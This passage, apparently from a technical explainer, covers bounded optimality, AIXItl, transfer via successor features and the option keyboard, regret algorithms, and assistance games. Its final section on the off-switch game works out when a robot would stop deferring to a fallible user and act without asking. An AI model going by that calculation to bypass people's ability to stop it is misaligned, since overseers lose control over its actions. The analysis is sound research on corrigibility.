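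They also simulated the mail sorter, with 40 neural networks of different speeds and an assumed curve for how accuracy rises with running time. At the most productive setting, about six letters a minute, the best list did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the letters arrived more irregularly. Because the accuracy curve was assumed, the gain may differ in a real sorting office.

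### When nobody knows the deadline

An exactly optimal program may stop being optimal if the machine gets slightly faster or the deadlines shift. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Computer scientists similarly rate sorting algorithms by how fast the running time grows with the length of the list, ignoring constant factors.

A program l meets the weaker standard if there are a constant k and a level of complexity n₀ such that

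V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n), for every program l′ and every n > n₀

Here kM is the same machine made k times faster, and V* is the program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n. So in complex enough environments, running l on a machine k times faster is enough to match any other program's worst case. The definition speeds up the machine rather than giving the program more time because extra time would not help after a deadline has passed.

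With this slack, one program can handle unknown deadlines. The designer takes the best program for a very short deadline, then for twice that deadline, four times, and so on, and has the machine run them one after another. If only the fast and slow procedures were available and the deadlines were 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the machine would run nothing for the first deadline, the fast procedure for each of the next two, and the slow procedure for each of the last two.

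This universal program needs a machine four times as fast. Suppose the warning comes after 5 seconds. The program for an 8-second deadline is at least as good as any that can finish in 5. Running all the programs up to and including that one takes at most 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15.5 seconds on the old machine, which is less than 4 seconds on the faster one. In general, the next deadline on the list is less than twice the real one, and running all the programs up to it takes less than twice that next deadline, so the total is less than four times the real deadline. If the component programs need faster machines themselves, the factor is four times the largest speed-up any of them needs.

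On the original machine, the universal program finishes the fast program after 1 second, repeats it, and finishes the slow program after 6. Its score is 0.66, close to the optimal 0.69. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a small loss on the same hardware. If the deadline is always exactly 4 seconds, running the slow program alone scores 0.9, while the universal program has finished only the fast one by then and scores 0.6.

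The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. The airline's warning solves this, and where the loss from delay is known, the designer can supply a level of quality at which the agent should stop and act. Russell and Subramanian don't treat the case of an uncertain deadline without a warning, which they compare to deciding whether to publish a paper now or improve it and risk being scooped.

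### Searching through every short program

So far the designer has supplied the procedures. A more ambitious design compares the agent with every program up to a given length and running time. It comes from the theory of AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier.

No computer can run AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no algorithm can even produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on AIXI's next action. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Such an algorithm does exist if the agent is allowed to fall short of the best value by some small amount.

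Marcus Hutter, who introduced AIXI, also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. The name refers to its limits on time t and length l. He presented it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and explained it again in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

One might simply restrict AIXI to environments that short, fast programs can compute. Hutter rejects this because the agent would still plan by brute force. In chess it would outdo any player that searches by brute force in a reasonable time, but such players are very poor. AIXItl instead searches through programs for acting. Every candidate program must produce an action and an estimate of the total reward to expect if it stays in control. A candidate could win by giving absurdly high estimates, so AIXItl accepts only candidates with a mathematical proof that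 their estimates never exceed the true expected reward under AIXI's prior. It works as follows:

1. Before acting, it generates every string of a chosen length l_P and keeps those that are valid proofs of this kind.
2. It keeps the programs that these proofs are about, if they are at most l bits long.
3. In each cycle it runs all of them for up to t steps. A program that hasn't answered by then gets an estimate of 0.
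4. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate, observes the result and starts the next cycle.

Suppose the prior agrees with the original table of trips, where booking B was worth 6.3 and C was worth 4. A program that books A with an estimate of 9 could not pass the test, because A is worth only 2. A program that books B with an estimate of 6 could pass, as could one that books C with an estimate of 4, and AIXItl would book B.

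Hutter's theorem covers every program of length at most l and running time at most t whose proof fits within l_P. AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as any such program's in every cycle, whatever has happened before. The theorem compares estimates, not the rewards that the programs would earn, so it is weaker than it first appears. If the program that books B can justify an estimate of only 1, AIXItl will book C, and the user loses 2.3. Hutter acknowledges that some good programs may be unable to justify their actions in a reasonable time. He doubts that a program could solve complex problems without some process of justification, but grants that this process might not translate into a bound on reward.

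Each estimate also assumes that the same program stays in control, but AIXItl may switch programs in every cycle. One program might buy a non-refundable ticket as part of a plan that its successor can't complete. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through. He expects little trouble when the agent's tasks are only loosely connected, like separate games.

Each cycle takes time proportional to 2ˡ × t, and checking the proofs beforehand takes time proportional to l_P² × 2 to the power l_P. If programs were limited to 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, and each ran for one second, a single cycle would take about 10³⁰ seconds, or roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. Checking the proofs would take even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

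AIXItl therefore needs far more computation than any of the programs in its comparison class, so the theorem doesn't prove it bounded-optimal. If we ignore constant factors and the preparation, a machine that can carry out 10¹² steps per cycle could run AIXItl with l = 30 and t of about 900. The guarantee would cover 30-bit programs that run for 900 steps, but the same machine could run one much longer program for a trillion steps and might do far better. Russell and Subramanian would accept a program that needs a faster machine unless the required speedup were enormous, and the factor of 2ˡ that AIXItl needs is enormous for any useful l.

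*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes a family of agents without AIXItl's limit on program length. They are intended for studying the theoretical limits of computable agents, not for reducing the computation an agent needs.

### The choice of prior

Even with unlimited computing power, AIXItl would be only as good as its prior. AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. But Leike and Hutter show that it can matter greatly for an agent that acts. Their "dogmatic" prior gives a high probability to getting zero reward forever after leaving some fixed policy, which can keep AIXI on that policy indefinitely even if it is bad.

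With rewards between 0 and 1 and a threshold of ε, the prior makes any departure worth at most ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.01 that is 0.0099, so an assistant that keeps expecting 0.4 from booking C will never try B, however good B is.

They also construct an "indifference" prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The prior uses a language in which every program starts with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. All scramblings have equal weight, so every policy, including never booking anything, does equally well on average and is therefore optimal.

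These results are about AIXI, but the dogmatic prior causes the same trouble for AIXItl. A valid estimate can't exceed the expected reward under the prior, so no program that departs from C could have a valid estimate above 0.0099. AIXItl would instead choose a program that sticks to C with a proven estimate of 0.4.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that both languages are unnatural choices, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require a short translator between the chosen language and some standard language, but then the choice of standard would need a defence. The requirement also wouldn't rule out much. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic language needs at most 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. Translating in the other direction takes at most a fixed number of bits plus enough to describe the threshold and the policy, and a policy such as "always book C" is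 very short.

Another reply is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero whatever the language. But it must sometimes take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and the user would suffer the consequences. The problem also disappears in some restricted classes of environment. In Markov decision processes where the agent can always get back to any state, an agent whose planning horizon keeps growing approaches the optimum. For a travel assistant, this condition would mean that no booking ever did permanent harm.

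Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of language. This undermines the claim that AIXItl is universal more than it undermines bounded optimality, whose definition explicitly leaves the probabilities of the environments to the designer.

### What the designer has to know and compute

The designer must still supply the probabilities, which is a lot to ask. Suppose the designer of the airline program assumes the deadline is uniformly distributed, but the offers always end after 4.5 seconds. Running slow alone would be worth 0.9. The program that is optimal under the designer's assumption spends its first second on fast, so slow isn't ready in time and the user gets 0.6. Some other guarantees don't need such probabilities because they require only that no other strategy be clearly better.

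Russell and Subramanian say that the agent can learn its components from experience. Suppose a learning algorithm finds, for each running time, a procedure within ε of the best one, and estimates each procedure's quality to within ε_q. The program with the highest estimated quality that can be built from these procedures is then at most ε + 2ε_q worse than the true optimum. The estimation error counts twice because the estimate may be too high for the chosen program and too low for a better one. With ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. If the optimal program has two procedures, and each of the two bounds fails with probability 0.01 for each procedure, the result holds with probability at least 0.96.

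The proof assumes that new decisions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that this is too restrictive, since an agent that learns may change the situations it meets later. For example, an airline might shorten its offers once assistants started waiting for the warning. The learning theorem also assumes that the running times and the deadline distribution are known, and that the training examples record the user's utility rather than, say, the booking company's commission.

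The other difficulty is finding the best program. The definition of bounded optimality guarantees that one exists among the 2 to the power 2²⁶ candidates but gives no method for identifying it. Russell and Subramanian concede that the strict standard is probably hard to reach for richer classes of programs. They suggest accepting the asymptotic version and building large systems from parts that satisfy it. If the parts form a tree in which each takes input from only a few others, the work of dividing the available time among them grows only in proportion to the system's size. A designer can also make the search easier by shrinking the class of programs, for instance to ways of choosing among skills the agent has already learned, but the agent is then the best of a smaller set.

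Hutter defends AIXItl on the grounds that it reduces the problem of artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions". He accepts that it can be implemented directly only for toy problems at best, but argues that a formal theory is often a great step towards a solution even when nobody can compute what it describes. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) suggests that practical systems do something similar to AIXI, with heuristic search in place of brute force. Even if that is right, Hutter's theorem doesn't cover such systems, because its proof relies on trying every candidate.

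Some philosophers would keep the ideal standard and treat real agents' limits as irrelevant to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* discusses the demand that a person's beliefs be consistent. For someone with only 140 independent beliefs, a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them fully for consistency. Defenders of the ideal reply that physicists also start with frictionless models, and that better reasoners come closer to full consistency even if nobody reaches it.

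For a designer, though, coming closer to the ideal could mean either choosing more like a perfect agent or scoring higher. The slow procedure makes the choices most like a perfect agent's, but running it alone scores 0.54, while running the fast procedure and then the slow one scores 0.69. The ideal still helps measure the total shortfall. An agent that chose perfectly and instantly would score 1, so an assistant that runs only the slow procedure falls short by 0.46. Of this, 0.31 is the skill gap, which only a faster machine or better procedures could close. The remaining 0.15 is avoidable loss, which the designer could have prevented by choosing a different program for the same machine.

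## Getting the most from a fixed set of skills

Choosing among skills an agent has already learned is a much smaller problem than choosing among all the programs a machine can run. Suppose a travel assistant has learned a few skills for earlier users and now gets a new user who cares about different things. Learning a new skill would take a long time, and the user would have to put up with the failures along the way. But under certain conditions the assistant can immediately calculate what each old skill is worth to the new user and combine the skills into behavior that serves the user at least as well as any one of them.

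### What a skill is worth to a new user

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) splits the reward into features, φ, which record what happened at a step, and weights, w, which record how much the user cares about each feature. The reward is the weighted sum of the features, φ · w.

Take an invented two-day holiday that starts in a city, with one feature for culture and one for nature. On each day the assistant picks one of these options:

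| Day and place | Museums | Walks | Other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, city | 6 culture | 3 nature | Ferry to an island, no points |
| Day 2, city | 4 culture | 7 nature | None |
| Day 2, island | 8 culture | 8 nature | Guided tour, 7 culture and 7 nature |

The assistant has two skills. The museum skill always chooses museums, for a total of 10 culture and 0 nature, or (10, 0). The walking skill always chooses walks, for a total of (0, 10). The museum skill is the best possible plan for a user who cares only about culture, and the walking skill is the best possible plan for a user who cares only about nature.

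A skill's successor features, ψ(s, a), are the feature totals that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the skill from then on. Later steps count for less if there is a discount factor, but the holiday is short enough to ignore this. On the first day the successor features are:

| First day | Then the museum skill | Then the walking skill |
|---|---|---|
| Museums | (10, 0) | (6, 7) |
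| Walks | (4, 3) | (0, 10) |
| Ferry | (8, 0) | (0, 8) |

These totals don't depend on the user. To find the value Q of an action followed by a skill, the assistant multiplies the totals by the user's weights:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

For a user with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, each skill is worth 5. For a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the museum skill is worth 9 and the walking skill 1. The assistant needs no new experience to calculate these values. It can learn the successor features beforehand with the methods used to learn values, such as Q-learning, treating each feature as the reward.

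Barreto and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods vary. The successor features of a production plan are the quantities of goods it produces, and the weights are the prices. When prices change, the manufacturer can revalue every plan without trying any of them again.

The calculation is correct only if the environment behaves the same way for every user. If the island's museums close, the assistant has to learn its successor features again. It also needs to know the user's weights, which it may have to learn, and the features must cover everything the user cares about. The method can't handle preferences that no weighted sum of the features can express, but the designer can choose features that make this less restrictive. With finitely many states and actions, giving every possible transition its own feature lets a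 weighted sum express any reward that depends only on single steps. But even 100 states and 4 actions would need 40,000 features, so the designer has to find a shorter list.

### Switching between skills

Barreto and colleagues propose generalised policy improvement, a better rule than picking the most valuable skill and following it throughout. In each state, the assistant calculates the value of every combination of an action and a skill to follow after it, then takes the action from the most valuable combination. It repeats the calculation in the next state, so it may never follow any one skill for long.

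For the user with equal weights, the option with the highest value on the first day is a day of museums followed by the walking skill, worth 6.5. On the second day, walks are worth 3.5 and museums 2, so the assistant chooses walks. The user ends up with (6, 7), worth 6.5, whereas either skill alone would have given them 5.

The theorem guarantees that this rule does at least as well as every skill in the library, from every state. To see why, let Q_max(s, a) be the highest value that any skill gives to action a in state s. After taking action a, the agent could follow some skill i from the next state on, or it could use the rule for one step and then follow whichever skill gives that step its highest value. The second option is at least as good, because the rule takes the action with the highest Q_max, and skill i's own next action was among the candidates. So using the rule for one step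 before switching to a skill never lowers the value, and by the same argument, neither does using it for a second step or a third. With a discount factor below 1, what happens after the switch matters less the longer the agent postpones it. In the limit the agent uses the rule forever, and its value is still at least Q_max.

In practice the agent has only estimates of the values. If every estimate is within ε of the truth and the discount factor is γ, the guarantee becomes

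Q_rule(s, a) ≥ Q_max(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

A single decision can lose up to 2ε, because the agent may overrate the action it takes by ε and underrate a better one by ε. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up these losses over all future decisions. With an error of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the rule may fall short of the best skill by 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, it may fall short by 20, so even small errors can make the guarantee worthless for an agent that plans far ahead. The rule also tends to choose actions whose value is badly overestimated for one skill, because those actions are likely to rank first. Barreto and colleagues therefore kept correcting the estimates of whichever skill had determined the action in their experiments.

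Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, object that a guarantee to match the skills in the library may not be very useful if those skills are poor.

Adding skills can also make the rule do worse. Barreto and colleagues state that the rule does at least as well with the whole library as with any part of it, but the theorem doesn't show this, and a small example contradicts it. Suppose a three-day trip begins with a choice between a lake and a wine region, and the user values every point of culture, nature and food at 1. At the lake, the museum skill would collect 4 points of culture on the second day and 1 on the third, while the walking skill would collect 1 point of nature and then 4. In the wine region, each would collect 2 points in all. With these two skills, the rule therefore picks the lake, then the museum on the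 second day and the walk on the third, for a total of 8.

Now the assistant learns a food skill that collects 6 points in the wine region and 2 at the lake. On the first day, the rule values the lake at only 5, because its estimate is based on using a single skill from there on. The assistant therefore goes to the wine region, and the user gets 6 instead of 8. The theorem still holds, since 6 is at least as much as any skill gives alone. The user is worse off even though the guaranteed minimum has risen from 5 to 6. Learning a new skill can therefore make an assistant that switches between skills do worse, which can't happen to one that chooses a single trip from a table.

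Barreto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to cross four rooms to a goal, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. There were three classes of object, and the reward for each changed every 20,000 steps. Each change began a new task, and there were 250 tasks in all. Agents that used successor features collected more than twice as much reward on average as agents that reused old policies in a simpler way, which collected about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. All the agents kept learning during each task, so these results combine the benefit of the rule with that of faster learning. In a more direct test, a simulated robot arm practised reaching 4 of 12 targets. As it learned to reach one of them, it also got better at reaching all the others, including the 8 it never practised.

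### How far the result can be from the best

For the user with equal weights, the theorem guarantees 5 and the rule achieves 6.5. But the best holiday is the ferry followed by the guided tour, which gives (7, 7) and is worth 7. The rule misses it because neither skill would take the tour once on the island. The museum skill would visit museums and the walking skill would go on walks, so on the first day the ferry is worth only 4 under either skill. If the assistant were already on the island, the rule would choose the tour, whose value is then 7. The rule can find a good action that departs from its skills for one step, but it can miss a plan that departs from them for two.

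A second theorem of Barreto and colleagues compares the rule with the best policy anyone could follow for the new user. It assumes that each skill is optimal for some earlier weights. Let d be the distance between the new user's weights and the nearest of these earlier weights, and let φ_max be the greatest length that the list of features can have at any step. Then the user loses at most

2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

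A change of d in the weights changes the reward at each step by at most φ_max × d. At every step, the old skill may give the new user up to that much less reward, and the best policy may give up to that much more, which is why the bound contains a factor of 2.

Suppose φ_max is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, the estimates are exact and the new user's weights have length 1. Then no policy can be worth more than 10. If the nearest earlier user is at a distance of 0.05, the new user loses at most 1. At a distance of 0.5, the bound is 10, which any policy meets if rewards can't be negative. In general, when rewards can't be negative, the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches half the length of the user's weights. The holiday-maker with equal weights is well beyond this point, since both the distance and the length are about 0.71.

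An assistant could train enough skills that every new user's weights would be close to those of at least one skill. If there are two features and the weights add up to 1, then 15 evenly spaced skills put every user within 0.05 of a skill. With three features, it takes more than a hundred. Barreto and colleagues also suggest that a designer who is short of memory could store a new skill only if its weights are far enough from those already in the library. But the distance between weights is a crude guide to which skills an assistant needs, because many users with quite different weights may want the same holiday.

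### Libraries that are enough for every user

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, show that the rule is optimal for every user whose utility is a weighted sum of the features if the library forms a "convex coverage set". This is a coverage set like that of Vamplew and colleagues, but only for users with weighted-sum utilities. For each of these users, the library already contains an optimal skill, and the rule does at least as well as that skill.

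For the holiday, three skills are enough. Users who give culture a weight above 0.7 should get the museum skill, those who give it less than 0.3 should get the walking skill, and everyone in between should get the tour. With this library the assistant doesn't need to switch between skills, because picking the best one at the start is optimal. Switching helps while the library is incomplete. With only the museum and walking skills, an assistant that sticks to one of them can lose up to 2 compared with the best holiday, while one that switches never loses more than about 0.64, whatever the user's weights.

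To build the library, the designer has to decide which weights to train for. Alegre and colleagues use the fact that the best single skill's shortfall is always greatest at a "corner", a set of weights where one skill stops being the best and another takes over. Their algorithm, SFOLS, would handle the holiday as follows:

1. It trains for culture alone and for nature alone, and gets the museum skill and the walking skill.
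2. These are equally good at weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so it trains there next and finds the tour.
3. The tour creates two new corners, at culture weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Training at these finds nothing better than the skills already in the library, so the algorithm stops.

This takes five rounds of training. In general, the number of rounds is at most proportional to the number of skills in the complete set plus the number of corners. If there are many corners, the algorithm starts with the one where the possible improvement is greatest. It calculates an upper limit on the improvement from the best values at the weights it has already trained for. At equal weights, for example, the best holiday can't be worth more than 10, since no holiday has more than 10 points of either feature. The current skills give 5, so the improvement can't exceed 5, and the actual improvement is 2.

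Alegre and colleagues tested SFOLS on a simulated submarine task in which the goals are to find treasure and save time. After the algorithm trained three skills, switching between them reproduced every policy in the complete coverage set. On a robot arm with four targets, five skills were enough to solve the problem, and the competing methods didn't reach the same performance with three times as many. One competitor trains each new skill for the weights on which the existing library does worst in absolute terms. It stopped early with a suboptimal library, because a low score may only mean that no policy can do well on those weights.

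With a complete coverage set, the agent is guaranteed to do as well as any policy possible in the environment, not just any skill in its library. To build this set, the agent has to learn an optimal skill for each set of weights the algorithm selects. If each skill is only within some margin of optimal, the finished library is optimal within that margin. The number of skills is a more serious obstacle, since it often grows exponentially with the number of features.

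Alver and Precup show that in some environments, an agent that trains only one skill per feature can earn the highest possible total reward for every set of weights by switching between those skills. The environment must be deterministic, and each feature must be either absent or present in a fixed amount. The agent must also be able to collect each feature without affecting the others, for example by picking up red objects while avoiding green ones. But the total reward ignores discounting, so an agent that collects everything in 10 steps counts as no better than one that takes 50. The method did poorly when Alegre and colleagues tested it with discounted rewards, and they suggest that ignoring discounting is the reason.

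### The option keyboard

The agent can also do more with a small library of skills by changing the weights as it goes along. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) uses Richard Sutton's analogy of skills as piano keys and combinations of skills as chords. A robot that can walk and grasp objects should be able to do both at once without learning the combination as a third skill. To combine skills, the agent sets a weight for each skill's goal and applies the switching rule with those weights. Positive weights for walking and grasping produce both behaviours together, while a negative weight for grasping makes the robot avoid objects as it walks. The resulting action can be one that none of the individual skills would produce.

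A higher-level policy, the meta-policy, decides which chord to play. In the holiday example, it can find the tour with just the museum and walking skills. On the first day it sets the weights to −0.1 for culture and −1 for nature. The highest values are then −1 for museums, −3.4 for walks and −0.8 for the ferry, so the rule chooses the ferry. On the second day it sets both weights to 1, and the rule chooses the tour with a value of 14 against 8 for each alternative. The meta-policy has to learn through training that the first day's weights lead to the right action, even though they don't describe the user, who likes both features.

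Until recently, designers who used the keyboard had to choose its skills by hand or assume they were given. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm called the Option Keyboard Basis (OKB) that selects them. It starts with one skill, usually for equal weights, and trains the meta-policy for a range of users. It then checks whether any action would do better for a user than the one the meta-policy chooses. If the meta-policy is fully trained, the keyboard can't produce such an action with its present skills, so the algorithm trains another skill for that user. It stops when it finds no more such actions.

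Alegre and colleagues prove that the finished keyboard is optimal for every weighted sum of the features and never needs more skills than a complete coverage set. The proof assumes that training always finds an optimal skill, and that it finds the right meta-policy whenever one exists. The keyboard doesn't always need fewer skills, though. If the environment consists of separate corridors and each type of user needs a different one, it may need as many as the coverage set. Where it does need fewer, the agent has to learn the meta-policy instead. In an example as small as the holiday, this is no easier than planning the holiday from scratch. They expect it to be easier than planning from scratch in larger problems, because the meta-policy can often keep the same weights for many steps while the skills handle the details.

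Their experiments support this to some extent. They ran each one 15 times and gave OKB and SFOLS the same amount of practice, although OKB used half of its practice to train the meta-policy. In a simulation where a mining cart collects two kinds of ore and tries to save fuel, OKB was close to optimal with only two or three skills. In another, a robot arm moves a block towards several targets, each of which is a feature. OKB's lead over SFOLS grew as the number of targets went from two to eight. However, a version of OKB that picked its training weights at random came closer to the full algorithm as targets were added, so careful selection of skills seems to matter less in larger problems. Alegre and colleagues stopped the meta-policy's training after five rounds at a time instead of continuing until no corners were left, and they checked for missing actions only in a sample of past experience.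 The proof of optimality therefore doesn't strictly apply to these results, which show good average performance.

The keyboard can also serve some users whose preferences aren't a weighted sum. It can represent the best policy for such a user if, in every state, the best action would also be best for some user with fixed weights. In one test, an agent had to collect all the items of one type before any of the other. An ordinary learning agent failed to learn this from scratch. OKB and the method of Alver and Precup both succeeded, and OKB needed less practice.

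Even with a complete coverage set, an agent can't serve every user. Suppose four actions lead to feature totals of (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). No weights can make the last action score higher than all the others, because its totals are the average of the other three. But a user might want exactly one of each feature and dislike any more. Alegre and colleagues use a counterexample of this kind to prove that the keyboard can fail when a user's weights depend on the state.

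### When the agent doesn't know what its skills are worth

All of these methods need at least rough estimates of the skills' values. Suppose instead that the assistant has 10 booking skills and no idea which is best. It makes one booking per round, and each booking gives the user a gain between 0 and 1. The gains needn't follow fixed probabilities, and an opponent might even have chosen them in advance to mislead the assistant.

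The assistant can be sure of doing nearly as well as the skill that turns out to have been the best, though even that skill might earn nothing. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced an algorithm for this, called Hedge, in the 1990s. It starts by giving every skill a score of 1. In each round it picks a skill at random, with probability proportional to its score. It then multiplies every skill's score by e^(ηg), where g is what that skill would have earned in that round and η is a small number that controls how quickly the algorithm reacts.

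With T rounds and N skills, the best choice of η is the square root of (8 ln N)/T. Hedge's expected regret against the best single skill is then at most

√(T ln N / 2)

For 10,000 rounds and 10 skills, η is about 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107, or roughly 0.011 per round. If one skill earns 0.5 more per round than another for 100 rounds, Hedge becomes more than eight times as likely to choose it as the other.

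The proof tracks the sum of all the scores, which starts at N. The final sum is at least as large as the best skill's score, so its logarithm is at least η times the best skill's total gain. In each round, the logarithm of the sum rises by at most η times Hedge's expected gain, plus η²/8. Together, these bounds imply that the regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and the chosen η minimizes this bound.

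Hedge needs feedback on how well every skill would have done, including the ones it didn't use. This is realistic for a trading program whose orders are too small to move the market, since the day's prices show how each strategy would have done. A travel assistant usually learns only how the booking it made turned out, so it has to try skills partly to learn about them, which can mean worse bookings for the user.

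Exp3, an algorithm by Peter Auer and colleagues, adapts Hedge to this case. In each round, it divides the shortfall of the skill it picked (1 minus the gain) by the probability it had of picking that skill, and records a shortfall of 0 for the others. These estimates are very inaccurate in any one round but correct on average. The regret is at most √(2TN ln N), which is about 679 in the example, more than six times the earlier bound.

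The gap between the two bounds grows with the number of skills. With 1,000 skills, Hedge's bound rises only to about 186, while Exp3's rises to about 11,750. The Exp3 bound then guarantees nothing, because regret over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000. A better algorithm could not avoid most of this increase, because the worst-case regret of any method that sees only its own results must grow roughly with the square root of the number of skills. So an assistant that learns only from its own bookings may be better off with a small library of good skills.

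Both bounds compare the agent with a single skill used in every round. Suppose one skill earns 1 on weekdays and nothing at weekends, another does the reverse, and the rest earn nothing. Over 10,000 days the weekday skill earns about 7,143, so an assistant that earns 7,036 satisfies Hedge's guarantee, even though switching between the two skills at the right times would have earned 10,000. The designer can correct this by adding "use the first skill on weekdays and the second at weekends" to the library as an eleventh skill, which raises Hedge's bound only from about 107 to 110.

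The comparison also treats the sequence of rounds as fixed. If two bad bookings early on make a user give up long trips, all later rounds are about short ones. A skill for long trips then looks poor in hindsight, although the user might have kept taking them if the assistant had used that skill from the start. Hedge can then have almost no regret even though its early bookings made the user miss years of good holidays.

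## When the agent does not know what the user wants

The methods for combining skills need either the user's weights or the gain from each booking, and a new user may supply neither. An assistant that knows exactly what its skills achieve can still book the wrong holiday, because it doesn't know whether this user prefers museums or walks. It has to learn the user's preferences while already acting for them.

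### One set of preferences, two players

Russell's work with Subramanian took the utility function as given. He later argued that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, so a machine shouldn't treat a stated objective as the last word. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
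2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has states, actions for the user and for the assistant, transition probabilities, a discount factor γ, a set Θ of possible preferences, and a prior over the starting state and the preferences. At the start, chance picks the user's preferences θ according to the prior. The user knows θ and the assistant doesn't. At each step both players act, and both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the user's action and a_R the assistant's. If the user follows policy π_H and the assistant follows π_R, the value of the pair is

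J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)], summed over all steps t

The assistant's policy can depend on everything it has seen, but not on θ.

An optimal pair has the highest J of all pairs of policies. A best response has the highest J of all assistant policies for one fixed user policy. In both cases the expectation depends on the prior and on a model of how people with given preferences behave, and in practice a designer supplies both. The guarantee therefore covers the average over the users the designer imagined, not the particular person who bought the assistant.

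The two-day holiday shows why a good policy includes asking and waiting. Suppose half of all users care only about culture and half only about nature. The museum and walking skills each give 10 to the right kind of user and 0 to the wrong kind, while the ferry and the tour give 7 to either. An assistant that can't learn more should book the tour. If it can ask a question that annoys the user by 1 point, it should ask, because it can then book the right skill for a net value of 9. If it will learn the user's taste at dinner on the first day anyway, it can start with museums and leave the second day open. A culture lover then gets 10 and a nature lover 7, for an average of 8.5 without asking.

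Uncertainty about preferences changes what the agent should do only because the user can still reveal something about them. If the agent could never learn more, it could replace its prior with an average user and ignore the uncertainty. Uncertain rewards in Markov decision processes are usually treated this way, and doing so here leads to the tour.

Users also have an incentive to act informatively because this makes the robot more helpful, according to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best behaviour for a user working alone can be suboptimal in the game, since the assistant may learn too little from it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested this with a simulated cook and a robot that didn't know the recipe. When the pair acted optimally, they made the right dish every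 time. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the cook as working alone, learned less efficiently and was more likely to make a mistake.

### The off-switch game

The same reasoning gives an agent a motive to let its user stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the user decide whether to switch the robot off. Suppose, as an illustration, that the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the user knows which is true and never makes mistakes.

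| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than the next best option. If the user never makes mistakes, this advantage always equals the smaller of the expected gain from good plans (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected harm from bad ones (0.4 × 10 = 4). It can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot waits because the user's decision shows whether the plan is good, so it doesn't need an instinct to obey.

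If the user makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p. Waiting beats acting only if p is below 0.4. When the stakes are equal, as here, the robot waits only if the user is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan stops waiting once the user errs more than 5 per cent of the time, and one that is completely sure waits only for a user who never errs. When the stakes are unequal, switching itself off can be the robot's best option. If a bad plan is worth −100, acting is worth −34 and waiting is worth 6 − 46p, so the robot should switch itself off for any p above 0.13.

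Acting without asking is sometimes acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

Their more general result assumes that people err mainly when little is at stake. The user lets a plan worth U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β = 5, the user wrongly stops a plan worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time and one worth 1 about 45 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then the advantage of waiting is

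σ² × (average slope of the user's response) − |μ| × (probability that the user overrules the robot)

The second part is what the robot would lose if the user overruled it at random. The first part makes up for this loss if the robot is uncertain enough and the user is noticeably more likely to agree to better plans.

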